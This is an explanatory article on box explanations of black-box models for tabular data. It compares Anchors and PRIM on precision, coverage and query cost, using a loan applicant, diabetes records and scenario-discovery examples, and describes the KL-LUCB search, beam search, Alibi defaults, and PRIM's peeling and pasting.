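# Anchors, PRIM and related box searches as explanations of black-box models on tabular data

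## Box explanations and the measures used to compare them

A box explanation of a single prediction by a machine-learning model gives, for every input feature, the values that the feature can take while the prediction stays the same or almost the same. Box explanations suit tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature, such as an applicant's age or type of housing. The explanation gives an interval for each numeric feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical feature. Together these restrictions define a rectangular region in the space of possible inputs, called the box. A box can be written as a rule made up of several conditions, each on one feature, joined by "and".

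Box explanations are mostly of interest for black-box models. A black-box model takes inputs and returns predictions, but the explanation method does not use its internal workings. A query is one evaluation of the model on one input row. A method that needs only queries is model-agnostic. It works equally well on a neural network, a random forest or a scoring service that a bank rents from a vendor, because a user can send a row to any of them and read the prediction. The drawback is that queries reveal the model's predictions only at the queried points, so its predictions elsewhere must be inferred.

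Several algorithms search for boxes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method of that name, which builds a rule by adding conditions and querying the model on fresh samples. *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) proposed the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), a statistical tool that shrinks a large box over points with known outcomes. Two related algorithms are MaxBox, which looks for the largest box free of counterexamples, and MAIRE, which moves the edges of a box by gradient-based optimisation. These algorithms can return quite different boxes for the same prediction, so a comparison needs measures of how reliable a box is, how much it covers, and how many queries the search used.

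### A loan application

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 22-year-old woman who asks a bank for 4,000 euros to buy a car. She has a skilled job, rents her home, and has little in savings and a moderate balance in her checking account. A model that sorts applications into low, moderate and high risk classifies hers as moderate, and the bank turns her down. The table shows a box for this prediction, which the researchers computed with MaxBox and then refined, beside the ranges that result from changing one feature at a time.

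| Feature | Customer | Box | One feature changed alone | Range in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | female, male | female, male | female, male |
| Savings | little | little, moderate, rich | little, moderate, rich | little, moderate, rich |
| Purpose | car | car, radio/TV, furniture, others | car, radio/TV, furniture, others | car, radio/TV, furniture, others |
| Age | 22 | 19 to 22 | 19 to 75 | 19 to 75 |
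| Job | skilled | skilled, highly skilled | unskilled, skilled, highly skilled | unskilled, skilled, highly skilled |
| Housing | rent | rent | own, free, rent | own, free, rent |
| Checking account | moderate | little, moderate | little, moderate | little, moderate, rich |
| Amount (euros) | 4,000 | 4,000 to 5,389 | 2,127 to 8,424 | 276 to 18,424 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 26 to 33 | 6 to 44 | 6 to 72 |

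The entries in the box column apply jointly. An applicant whose nine values all fall within their ranges should receive a moderate-risk prediction, whatever the combination. The categorical features alone allow 96 combinations, and age, amount and duration can also vary within each.

The ranges in the one-feature column are wider because only one value changes while the other eight stay as they are. The amount alone could rise to 8,424 euros without a change of class, but the box stops at 5,389 because it has to hold for every combination of values inside it. A loan of 8,000 euros may be a moderate risk for this customer and a high risk for someone with the same profile but a longer term and an emptier account. A box with no disagreeing points can never extend beyond the one-feature ranges, because a value that changes the prediction on its own cannot be in the box.

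Two of the customer's values lie exactly on an edge of the box. She is 22, the highest age in the box, and she asks for 4,000 euros, the lowest amount. A box is a sufficient condition for a prediction, so it doesn't show whether the prediction changes outside it. The model would not necessarily classify her differently at 23. According to the one-feature column, she could be 75 and still be a moderate risk, with everything else unchanged.

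A reader can use the box to form "even if" statements, called semi-factual explanations. Even with moderate savings and a highly skilled job, this customer would remain a moderate risk, which helps to justify why the model did not put her in the low-risk class. Even with little in her checking account, she would also remain a moderate risk, so she has some margin before she falls into the high-risk class. Both statements rely on the reader knowing that larger balances and better jobs normally lower a bank's risk, which the box does not show. The box also does not show how she could get the loan. That requires a counterfactual explanation, an example of a changed application with a different outcome.

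The widths of the ranges are also informative, though less directly. Sex, savings and purpose keep their full range, which suggests that they do not affect the prediction in this region. Dandl and colleagues prove two results that support this reading. A feature that the model ignores keeps its full range if the box is maximal, meaning that no edge can move outward without including a disagreeing point. A feature that matters locally has a restricted range if every point in the box agrees. A search that stops too early can therefore make an irrelevant feature look important, and a relevant feature can keep its full range if the box contains a few disagreeing points. The full range for sex also does not show that the model is fair, because it concerns only one small region around one customer.

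### Precision and coverage

Write f for the model, x' for the explained instance (here, the customer's row) and B for the box. Write Y' for the target interval, the range of predictions that count as the same as f(x'). In the loan example, Y' might contain all predicted default probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6. Two probabilities then describe the box:

precision(B) = P( f(x) ∈ Y' given that x ∈ B )

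coverage(B) = P( x ∈ B )

Precision is the share of points inside the box whose prediction agrees with that of the explained instance x'. Coverage is the share of all points that fall inside the box. In practice, both are estimates from a finite sample. If 80 of 1,000 sampled points lie in the box and 76 of them agree with x', the estimates are 76/80 = 0.95 for precision and 80/1,000 = 0.08 for coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues use the same two measures for classifiers, where agreement means the same predicted class. They ask for a precision of at least 0.95, while Dandl and colleagues aim for 1.

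The probabilities in these formulas depend on the distribution from which the points are sampled. Changing that distribution can change both numbers even when the model and the box stay the same. In the loan example, if every feature is drawn uniformly and independently from its range in the data, the amount falls between 4,000 and 5,389 euros about 8% of the time. Fewer than one point in ten thousand also meets the conditions on age, duration, job, housing and checking account, and so lands in the box. The share of actual customers in the box could be far higher, because loan amounts tend to bunch at the lower end and young people rent more often than older people do.

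Precision also depends on which points it is measured on. Suppose the model predicts high risk everywhere in a box except one corner, which takes up a tenth of the box's volume and contains no applicants from the training data. The box's precision for high risk is then 1 on the training rows and 0.9 under uniform sampling.

Both figures are correct. Uniform sampling tests the model across the whole box, including on combinations of values that may never occur, and Dandl and colleagues prefer it when the aim is to be faithful to the model. Training rows reflect the cases the model is likely to receive, but a table with many columns may have very few of them near x'. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues compromise by holding the features in the rule fixed and filling in the rest of the row from a validation dataset. A precision of 0.95 therefore means little without knowing where the points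 came from, and comparing two methods requires scoring both on the same distribution.

### Explaining one prediction or describing the whole model

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, for instance by showing where in the input space its output is high. Either can be a box, so the two are easy to confuse.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors for local explanation. They assume that a complex model may be impossible to describe briefly as a whole yet behave simply around a single case. The rule must hold for x' and applies only where all its conditions are met, so a reader can tell which other cases it covers. They contrast this with LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear model around x' and returns a weight for each feature but does not show how far from x' the weights remain valid.

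They tested the contrast on 26 students with some training in machine learning, who had to predict a model's output on new rows and could answer "I don't know". On a dataset about income, after one explanation, students who had seen an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, against 68% for those who had seen a LIME explanation. They made predictions for only 43% of rows, against 89% with LIME, as one would hope with a rule that shows where it applies. But on data about the rearrest of former prisoners, both groups were about 98% accurate after one explanation, and on the income data the LIME group was slightly more accurate after two. Students were also faster with anchors in every comparison on tabular data.

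Friedman and Fisher designed PRIM to find regions of the input space where an output is considerably larger, or smaller, than its average over the whole domain. This is a global problem, with no individual instance to explain. Medical statisticians use PRIM to look for groups of patients with unusual outcomes. *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART* (Ott and Hapfelmeier, 2017) studies this application. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes PRIM as the predominant algorithm in scenario discovery. In scenario discovery, an analyst runs a simulation many times with varied inputs, marks the runs with outcomes of interest, such as the failure of a policy, and searches for the input ranges that tend to produce them.

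PRIM, applied unchanged to the bank's model, might return a box of applicants with a high predicted risk. That could be useful to the bank, but the 22-year-old customer might well be outside the box, and then it would explain nothing about her. To serve as a local method, PRIM needs a different definition of a good outcome and a guarantee that x' stays in the box. Changing the outcome is simple in principle. Each point is labelled 1 if its prediction lies in the target interval and 0 otherwise. The mean label inside a box, which PRIM tries to raise, is then the precision.

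### One word for two quantities

These methods were developed in different fields, so their terminology conflicts. The most confusing term is "coverage", which means one thing in work on explanations and another in work on simulation models.

| Quantity | Explanations of predictions | PRIM in statistics | Simulation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points in the box that are positive (that agree with x') | precision | target, or box mean, for 0/1 outcomes | density |
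| Share of all points that lie in the box | coverage | support | mass |
| Share of all positive points that lie in the box | recall | no standard term | coverage |

Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, notes that density is what statistical learning calls precision, and that coverage, in the sense used in simulation, is recall. If a box contains S₁ positive and S₀ negative points, and there are N₁ positive points overall, density is S₁/(S₁ + S₀) and coverage in this sense is S₁/N₁.

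*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench toolkit, applies PRIM to 882 simulation runs, 89 of which are of interest. One of the resulting boxes holds 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 45/89, or 0.51. The software prints this recall as "coverage", but coverage in the sense used for Anchors is 45/882, or 0.05. Anyone who read the printed figure in the Anchors sense would overestimate the size of the box about tenfold.

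A single equation connects the quantities:

recall = precision × coverage ÷ (share of positive points in the whole sample)

For the box with 45 runs, this gives a recall of 1 × 0.051 ÷ 0.101 = 0.51. Recall cannot exceed 1, so if a box is pure, meaning every evaluated point in it is positive, its coverage can be at most the share of all points that are positive, about 10% in this dataset. Low coverage may therefore result from a rare prediction rather than a poor search.

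### Why the measures pull against each other

Enlarging a box never lowers its coverage, and precision doesn't fall as long as the added points all agree with the prediction being explained. But a box has straight edges and the model's boundary usually does not, so a growing box usually takes in some disagreeing points before it contains all the agreeing ones. In the EMA Workbench data, adding 42 runs to a box, for a total of 87, raises recall to 0.75, but only 22 of the added runs are of interest, so precision drops to 0.77. TMIP-EMAT's *PRIM*, the documentation of a toolkit for transport models, gives an example with 5,000 simulated cases, in which a box holding 5.7% of the cases has a precision of 0.996 and one holding 27.4% has a precision of 0.71.

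A global search can look for a part of the input space where the trade-off between accuracy and coverage is favourable, but a local search has to work around x', wherever it lies. For one model of loan defaults, Ribeiro and colleagues report an anchor with a single condition. A FICO score (the standard American credit rating) of 649 or lower is enough for the model to predict a bad loan. Another of their models predicts that a man's income is above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his row flips the prediction, and the anchor needs nine conditions on a row of twelve features, so it is accurate but applies to hardly anyone else.

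Estimating precision requires querying the model, because each point must be evaluated to see whether it agrees with x'. Coverage needs no queries, since checking whether a point lies in a box only involves comparing its values with the edges. Rare disagreements take many queries to find. If 1% of the points in a box disagree, 50 random queries will miss all of them about 60% of the time, and it takes around 300 queries to reduce that chance to 5%. A search repeats this kind of check for many candidate boxes. The queries take little time with a small model on a laptop, but when each one is a paid call to a remote service or a lengthy simulation run, the number needed can determine which method is practical.

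## How Anchors builds a rule one condition at a time

Anchors chooses which rows to query while it searches. It queries a few rows for each short candidate rule, and queries more only where the results are too close to call. Most rule learners start from a fixed table of labelled examples. Querying a black-box model on a very large random sample would produce such a table, but Ribeiro and colleagues rejected this approach because it would take too many queries, especially for text.

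### The optimisation problem

A rule A is a set of conditions that the explained instance x' meets. Write D for the sampling distribution, and D(·|A) for the distribution of rows when the features in A may take only the values that the rule allows. Anchors measures precision, prec(A), on rows from D(·|A) and coverage, cov(A), on rows from D. The problem that it tries to solve is

maximise cov(A) subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

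Here τ is the required precision and δ is a small probability of error. Since the search can only estimate precision, the constraint requires the precision to be at least τ only with high probability. The outer probability is over the random samples the search draws, not over the cases the model will be applied to later.

An exact solution would require checking every possible rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The open-source explanation library Alibi by default cuts each numeric feature into four bins at its quartiles, according to its reference page, Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* turns each of the three cut points into one condition, either "at most this value" or "above this value", whichever is true of x'. An interval such as 28 < age ≤ 37 therefore takes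 two conditions. The 22-year-old loan applicant's three numeric features give nine conditions, and her six categorical features add one each, such as "housing = rent". These 15 conditions combine in 32,768 ways, some of them redundant. Ten more categorical features would bring the number to over 33 million.

### Candidate rules and the rows that test them

The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to every row. Its precision is the share of sampled rows that receive the same prediction as x'. If a model classifies 99% of applicants as moderate risk, the empty rule already meets the precision threshold, and the explanation for a moderate-risk applicant is that no particular feature is needed. Alibi checks whether the empty rule is enough with an initial sample of 100 rows.

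If the empty rule fails, the search forms every rule with one condition and estimates the precision of each. To test "housing = rent", it takes random rows from the data, such as a 45-year-old homeowner who wants 2,000 euros for furniture, changes the housing entry in each to "rent", and queries the model on the altered rows. The search keeps the most precise candidate, forms every rule that adds one more condition to it, and repeats until a rule meets the precision requirement.

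A numeric condition allows a range of values, so there is no single value to write into the row. Alibi instead picks a second training row that meets the whole rule and copies its values for the features in the rule. The copied values fit together, but they may not fit the rest of the first row. In census data, for instance, a rule that includes "relationship = husband" can produce female husbands. When too few training rows meet all the conditions of a long rule, Alibi fills the remaining samples with values from several rows that each meet only part of the rule, which can make the samples even less realistic.

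### Choosing between candidates with few queries

Using a fixed number of queries per candidate would waste queries, because a few rows are usually enough to identify a poor candidate, while two good ones can be hard to separate. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. In the pure-exploration version, the gambler only wants to identify the best machine in as few pulls as possible, regardless of winnings.

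Each candidate rule is an arm. A pull draws one row from D(·|A) and queries the model on it, and the reward is 1 if the prediction agrees with f(x') and 0 if it does not. The long-run average reward of an arm is therefore the precision of its rule. To decide which arm to pull, Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Query some rows for every candidate and compute the share that agrees with x'.
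2. Take the candidate with the highest share and compute a lower confidence bound on its precision.
3. Among the other candidates, find the one with the highest upper confidence bound.
4. If that upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by more than a tolerance ε, query more rows for these two candidates and go back to step 2. Otherwise, keep the leader.

"KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an observed share p and a possible true precision q, it is

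kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

After n rows, the confidence bounds are the lowest and highest q for which n × kl(p, q) ≤ β. In Seldon's published search code for Alibi, β rises slowly with the number of candidates and rounds, and is larger for smaller δ. With 15 candidates and δ = 0.1, β is about 14 in the first few rounds.

Suppose that 180 of 200 rows agree for "checking account = moderate" and 150 of 200 agree for "housing = rent". With β = 14, the lower bound for the checking account is 0.753 and the upper bound for housing is 0.885. The difference of 0.132 is larger than an ε of 0.1, so the search queries more rows for both. If the shares stay the same, the difference falls to 0.08 at 300 rows each, and the search keeps the checking account. A third candidate with 10 agreeing rows out of 50 has an upper bound of 0.57, so the search queries no more rows for it.

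With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that KL-LUCB keeps has a true precision within ε of the best candidate's. This tolerance is loose when ε is 0.1, but it affects only the choice of which condition to add. To decide whether to stop, the search separately compares τ with the lower and upper bounds on the chosen rule's precision. While τ lies between the bounds, the search keeps querying rows for that rule alone. The rule is an anchor once its lower bound is above τ, but needs another condition if its upper bound falls below τ.

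In unlucky cases, KL-LUCB can need a very large number of rows to separate two candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising ε or δ, or capping the number of samples.

### Beam search

A search that adds the best condition in each round is greedy. It cannot undo a poor early choice, and it does not take coverage into account. It tends to find rules with high coverage only because short rules usually have high coverage.

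Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the greedy version only to introduce the method. Their experiments use a beam search, which keeps the B best rules after each round. Suppose that "checking account = moderate" has the highest precision of any single condition but needs three more conditions to reach 0.95, while "housing = rent" and an upper limit on the amount reach 0.95 together. A greedy search keeps only the checking account condition after the first round, so it can't find the pair, but a beam search with B = 10 can because it also extends the other promising conditions.

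KL-LUCB needs a small change to select several rules at once. In Alibi's code, the search compares the rule with the lowest lower bound among the top B with the rule outside that group that has the highest upper bound. It queries the model on more rows for these two rules until the difference between those two bounds is within the tolerance.

Among the rules that pass the precision test, the search keeps the one with the highest coverage. It also discards any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor so far, because adding conditions can only reduce coverage. The search ends when no candidates are left. These coverage checks don't query the model. Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 rows drawn from the training data.

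Precision alone still determines which rules enter the beam. A wide rule with a precision of 0.96 can lose its place to ten narrow rules with a precision of 0.99, and the search then cannot return it. The algorithm also never removes a condition, so one that helped in the first round stays in the rule even if later conditions make it unnecessary. Beam search is more likely than greedy search to find a wide anchor, but it is not guaranteed to find the widest.

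### Settings in the experiments and in the software

Ribeiro and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments and did not test how sensitive the results are to them. Alibi's defaults differ in several ways.

| Setting | 2018 experiments | Alibi default for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Required precision (τ) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Tolerance between candidates (ε) | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Error probability (δ) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
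| Beam width (B) | 10 | 1 |
| Test for accepting a rule | lower bound above 0.95 | estimate at least 0.95 and lower bound above 0.90 |

Alibi's parameter names are easy to mix up, because "tau" sets the tolerance ε and "threshold" sets the required precision τ.

The beam width matters most, because it affects whether the software looks for the rule with the highest coverage at all. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the original package's text explainer and found that by default it minimises rule length instead of maximising coverage. Coverage can take a lot of computation for text, and users often have no collection of documents from which to estimate it. An early version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also explicitly minimised the number of conditions, subject to a precision requirement. It used a greedy search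 and a simpler type of confidence bound.

A rule's length is only a rough substitute for its coverage. A rule with one condition that 3% of rows meet is much narrower than a rule with two independent conditions that are each met by 60% of rows, which covers 36%.

Lopardo and colleagues studied only text, so their finding does not settle how the original package behaves on tables. For Alibi, Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module* lists an option, "stop_on_first", that makes the search return the first rule that passes. The option is on by default for text and off for tables, but with a beam width of 1 the search on tables still can't move on to a wider rule. Once the only rule in the beam has passed, every new candidate extends that rule and covers no more than it does, so the code discards them all and the search ends.

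By default, Alibi runs the greedy search on tables and returns the first valid rule it finds. That rule is usually short, but a different first condition might have led to one that was shorter or covered more rows. A user who wants the search from the 2018 experiments has to raise the beam width to 10. Published coverage figures for Anchors can also depend on the beam width.

Rules can also vary between runs. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) notes that several rules may pass when the model is confident about a text, and that the original package then picks one at random.

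Binning also departs from the theory by allowing the search to fail. In theory the search always succeeds, because a rule that fixes every feature to its exact value in x' has a precision of 1. But a numeric value can vary within its bin, and the prediction may change with it, so a rule with every available condition can still fall short of τ. Alibi then logs a warning and returns a rule that did not pass, so the user needs to check the precision printed beside it. The reference page describes this as the failed rule with the highest coverage, but the code selects the one with the highest estimated precision.

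### The 2018 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested Anchors on simulated users, comparing it with LIME, which uses local linear models. They used three tabular datasets: census records with incomes above or below $50,000 (adult), records of former prisoners and whether police rearrested them (rcdv), and loans from the Lending Club website (lending). On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They computed explanations for rows in a validation set and measured precision and coverage on a separate test set.

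The simulated user of an anchor predicts the model's output only on rows that meet all its conditions. It is less clear when a person would apply a LIME explanation, so the researchers simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applies the linear model to every row. The tuned user predicts only when the linear model's probability is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that average precision matched that of Anchors.

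| Dataset and model | Precision, Anchors (%) | Precision, naive LIME (%) | Coverage, Anchors (%) | Coverage, tuned LIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| adult, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| adult, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| rcdv, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| rcdv, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
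| rcdv, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| lending, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| lending, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Precision with anchors ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Two of the nine averages were slightly below the 95% that the search required. This can happen because the search measured precision on altered rows and the experiment measured it on real ones. Coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. At the lower end, a typical explanation of the neural network's rearrest predictions applied to about one row in 90.

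At equal precision, LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine cases and Anchors in four. However, the tuned LIME user had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers chose the thresholds by looking at the test set. The right threshold varied from 67% to 91%, and a person with a LIME explanation would not know which to use.

Each of the 26 students in the study worked with two datasets, adult and rcdv, and saw anchors for one and LIME explanations for the other. They first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, and then a second. Before the explanations and after each of them, the students tried to predict the model's output on ten random rows, and were told to answer only if they were very confident. In the table, perceived coverage is the share of rows on which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right.

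| Explanations seen | Precision, adult / rcdv (%) | Perceived coverage, adult / rcdv (%) | Seconds per prediction, adult / rcdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 83.1 | 79.6 / 63.5 | 29.8 / 35.7 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3 / 98.1 | 89.2 / 55.4 | 28.5 / 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 97.8 | 43.1 / 24.6 | 13.0 / 14.4 |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9 / 72.9 | 78.5 / 63.1 | 37.8 / 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 95.8 | 62.3 / 45.4 | 10.5 / 19.2 |

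The most consistent advantage of anchors is speed. On the adult data, students with two anchors took less than a third as long as students with two LIME explanations. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. Many said that checking a rule was easier than adding up the weights in a LIME explanation.

The precision results are less uniform. With two anchors on the adult data, precision was 87.4%, compared with roughly 95% or more in the other anchor conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues do not explain the drop. The students answered many more questions than they had after one anchor, so they may have begun to predict on rows that neither rule covered. The samples are also small. If the two groups were equal in size, the 87.4% is based on about 80 answers, and each precision figure for a single anchor is based on only about 30 to 60.

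Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives the share of all rows that students predicted correctly. After one explanation on the adult data, students with anchors were right on 43% of rows and wrong on none, while students with LIME were right on 61% and wrong on 28%. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is. After two explanations, both groups were wrong on about 8% of rows, but the LIME group was right on 71% and the anchor group on 54%. On the rcdv data, students did better with anchors after two explanations, with 2% wrong predictions against 17% for LIME and almost the same share of correct ones. On tabular data, the study therefore supports the claim that anchors are quick to apply and usually prevent overconfidence, but does not show that they always convey more about the model.

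### Over-specific and conflicting rules

Anchors have many conditions and cover few cases when x' lies close to the model's decision boundary or belongs to a rare class. An example is the man whose income prediction needed a nine-condition anchor, which leaves out only his type of employer, working hours and capital gain. A reader can learn from this rule that the case is borderline, but little about what drives the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be preferable here, because its weights at least show which features push the prediction up or down, although a reader may still apply them to the wrong cases.

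Two anchors can also conflict when a row meets the conditions of both but they give different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because each rule must be highly precise. If it happens, they would alert the user, recommend further investigation and perhaps raise the required precision.

High precision limits the overlap between two wide rules that make opposite predictions, but a narrow rule can still lie entirely inside a wide one. Suppose that an anchor for "low risk" covers 20% of applicants and an anchor for "high risk" covers 0.5%, all of whom also meet the conditions of the first. If the model predicts high risk for everyone the second anchor covers and low risk for everyone else the first one covers, the first still has a precision of 97.5%. Both rules pass at τ = 0.95, yet the wide one is wrong for every applicant covered by the narrow one, and someone who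 had seen only the wide rule would not know about the exception.

### Selecting several anchors to describe a model

One anchor describes a small part of a model's behaviour, but several together can reveal a pattern. Race and sex featured prominently in the anchors for the rearrest data. One anchor predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

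Anchors selects K rules for a user to read, aiming for the set that together covers as many validation rows as possible. The selection is greedy, starting with the rule that covers the most rows and then repeatedly adding the one that covers the most rows not yet covered. The number of new rows a rule would add never increases as the set grows, a property known as submodularity. For problems of this kind, greedy selection covers at least 63% as many rows as the best possible set of K rules. It also favours rules with little overlap, which leaves fewer opportunities for them to conflict.

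For the boosted trees on the rearrest data, a single anchor covered 4.8% of test rows on average, and ten selected anchors covered about 50%. Selected anchors covered more rows than selected LIME explanations at the same precision, but neither method had a clear lead when the researchers picked explanations at random. On easier problems, two rules selected with the 2016 version of the method covered 65% of the adult data, and two covered 81% of a dataset on hospital readmissions.

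The selection is limited to existing anchors, so someone has to run the full search for many rows first. In 2018, each run took between a few seconds and a few minutes. A set chosen for coverage also leaves out many borderline cases, because anchors are narrowest near the decision boundary. It describes the model best where its predictions are easy.

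## How PRIM shrinks and regrows a box

PRIM searches a table of points with known outcomes for a box in which the mean outcome is high, and it does not need a separate search around each row. The outcome can be a number, such as the sum a borrower failed to repay, or a 0/1 label, such as whether the borrower defaulted. For a 0/1 label, the mean is the share of ones. To look for low outcomes, an analyst multiplies every outcome by −1.

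### Peeling

The search starts with a box that contains every point and removes thin slices from its sides, one at a time. As Ott and Hapfelmeier describe it, peeling works as follows:

1. For each numeric feature, find the α and 1 − α quantiles of the points in the current box. The points below the lower quantile form one candidate slice and the points above the upper quantile form another.
2. For each categorical feature, treat the points in each remaining category as a further candidate slice.
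3. For every candidate, compute the mean outcome of the points that would be left without it.
4. Remove the slice that leaves the highest mean.
5. Repeat until the box's coverage falls to a chosen minimum, which statisticians call the minimum support.

The bank's data has three numeric features and six categorical ones with 18 categories between them, so the first peel has 24 candidates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants defaulted and α is 0.05. The 50 smallest loans include 2 defaults, and removing them leaves 198 defaults among 950 applicants, a mean of 0.208. The 50 oldest applicants include 8 defaults, and removing them leaves a mean of 0.202. PRIM therefore ranks removing the smallest loans above removing the oldest applicants.

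A category can hold far more than 5% of the points, which gives it an advantage. If 100 applicants live rent-free and 10 of them defaulted, removing that category leaves 190 defaults among 900 applicants, a mean of 0.211. This is higher than the mean after the cut on loan size, even though the small loans had a much lower default rate. A criterion that divided the gain by the number of points removed would choose the small loans. Arzamasov cites earlier work that found alternatives to the plain mean help when the inputs are of different kinds. According to ter Horst and colleagues, a modified criterion from 2016 is the only proposed improvement to PRIM that many analysts now use, because the most popular software applies it by default.

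PRIM can also handle missing values without filling them in. It treats "missing" as one more category of the feature, which a peel can remove like any other.

### Patience

Each peel is greedy, like a step in the simplest version of Anchors, but PRIM is "patient" because each peel removes very little, so a poor choice does limited damage and many later peels can make up for it. *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* contrasts this patience with the greedy strategy of most rule learners and the "semi-greedy" strategy of CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard decision-tree algorithm.

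If each peel removes a share α of the points in the current box, a share (1 − α)^k of all points remains after k peels. The peeling fraction α determines how many peels are possible before the box reaches the minimum support, here 5%.

| Peeling fraction α | Peels until less than half the points remain | Peels possible with at least 5% of points left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 298 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 58 |
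| 0.10 | 7 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 10 |

If each split in a decision tree halves the data, four splits leave about 6% of the points in each branch, whereas PRIM at α = 0.05 needs more than 50 steps to shrink its box that far. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (Dazard, Choe and colleagues, 2018) suggests that peeling may therefore learn more efficiently from the same data. The difference is one of degree, because PRIM's box also shrinks by a constant factor per step and a tree can also cut off a thin slice.

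If the peeling fraction α is too small, chance largely determines the mean of the points in a slice. With 250 points, for example, an α of 0.01 puts only two or three in the first slice. Ott and Hapfelmeier give 0.05 to 0.1 as the usual range. The manual for an R package by Duong (2026), *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, lists a default of 0.05 for both α and the minimum support, and attributes both defaults to Friedman and Fisher.

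### A sequence of nested boxes

Each peel produces a box inside the previous one. PRIM returns the whole sequence, from a box with all the points to one at the minimum support. A plot of the mean against coverage, known as the peeling trajectory, shows how each cut changes the mean and how much coverage it loses. A person then picks a box from the plot.

Ott and Hapfelmeier applied this to medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 35% of whom had tested positive for diabetes. The trajectory was smooth, with no obvious place to stop. They therefore asked for the largest box in which at least 80% of the women had tested positive. It contained 140 women, or 18% of the data, with these conditions:

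- plasma glucose above 129
- body mass index above 30, and not missing
- age above 24
- serum insulin between 126 and 544
- triceps skinfold thickness above 15 mm

Among the women outside the box, 25% had tested positive. An analyst who wanted a screening rule to catch more cases could have picked a wider box from the same run and accepted a lower share of positives inside it.

The search removes slices because they have a low mean in the data, but some are low only by chance, so the mean inside the final box is too optimistic. Dazard and colleagues, who note that critics faulted the original method for having no validation procedure or measure of significance, use repeated cross-validation to decide how many peels to make. Each time, they run the search on one part of the data and test the box on the rest. Arzamasov uses a simpler safeguard, computing the mean of each box on separate validation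 data and discarding all the boxes after the one with the highest mean.

### Pasting and repeated searches

Peeling sets each edge based on the points in the box at that step. Suppose an early peel removes the youngest applicants because, across all loans, few of them defaulted. Once later peels have restricted the box to large loans, young applicants with large loans may default as often as the applicants still in the box. The early cut is then unnecessary, but peeling cannot undo it.

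Pasting reverses peeling to correct cuts that removed too much. At each step, the search tries adding a thin slice to each side of the box and keeps the slice that gives the enlarged box the highest mean. It stops when any addition would lower the mean. Duong's package adds slices of 1% by default, which allows finer adjustments than the 5% peels.

Descriptions of pasting differ on whether a box can grow if its mean stays the same. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (Díaz-Pachón, Dazard and Rao, 2014) requires the mean to rise, while Arzamasov only requires that it not fall. A pure box already has a mean of 1, so it can never grow under the stricter rule, even into areas where every point is positive.

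Pasting often changes little. Arzamasov reports that leaving it out did not significantly affect the results, and many comparisons of PRIM variants test only peeling.

To find more than one region, the analyst removes the points inside the chosen box and runs the search again on the rest. Friedman and Fisher call this "covering", which is unrelated to coverage as a measure. In the diabetes data, covering produced three more boxes of 37, 29 and 29 women, with 81% to 83% of the women in each box having tested positive. About 15% of the remaining 533 women had tested positive.

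Each search after the first ignores the points inside earlier boxes, so a later box may overlap an earlier one, and its mean describes only those of its points that lie outside the earlier boxes. A reader therefore has to go through the boxes in order, as in a list of "if … else if …" rules, and use the first one that contains the point in question.

### Scenario discovery

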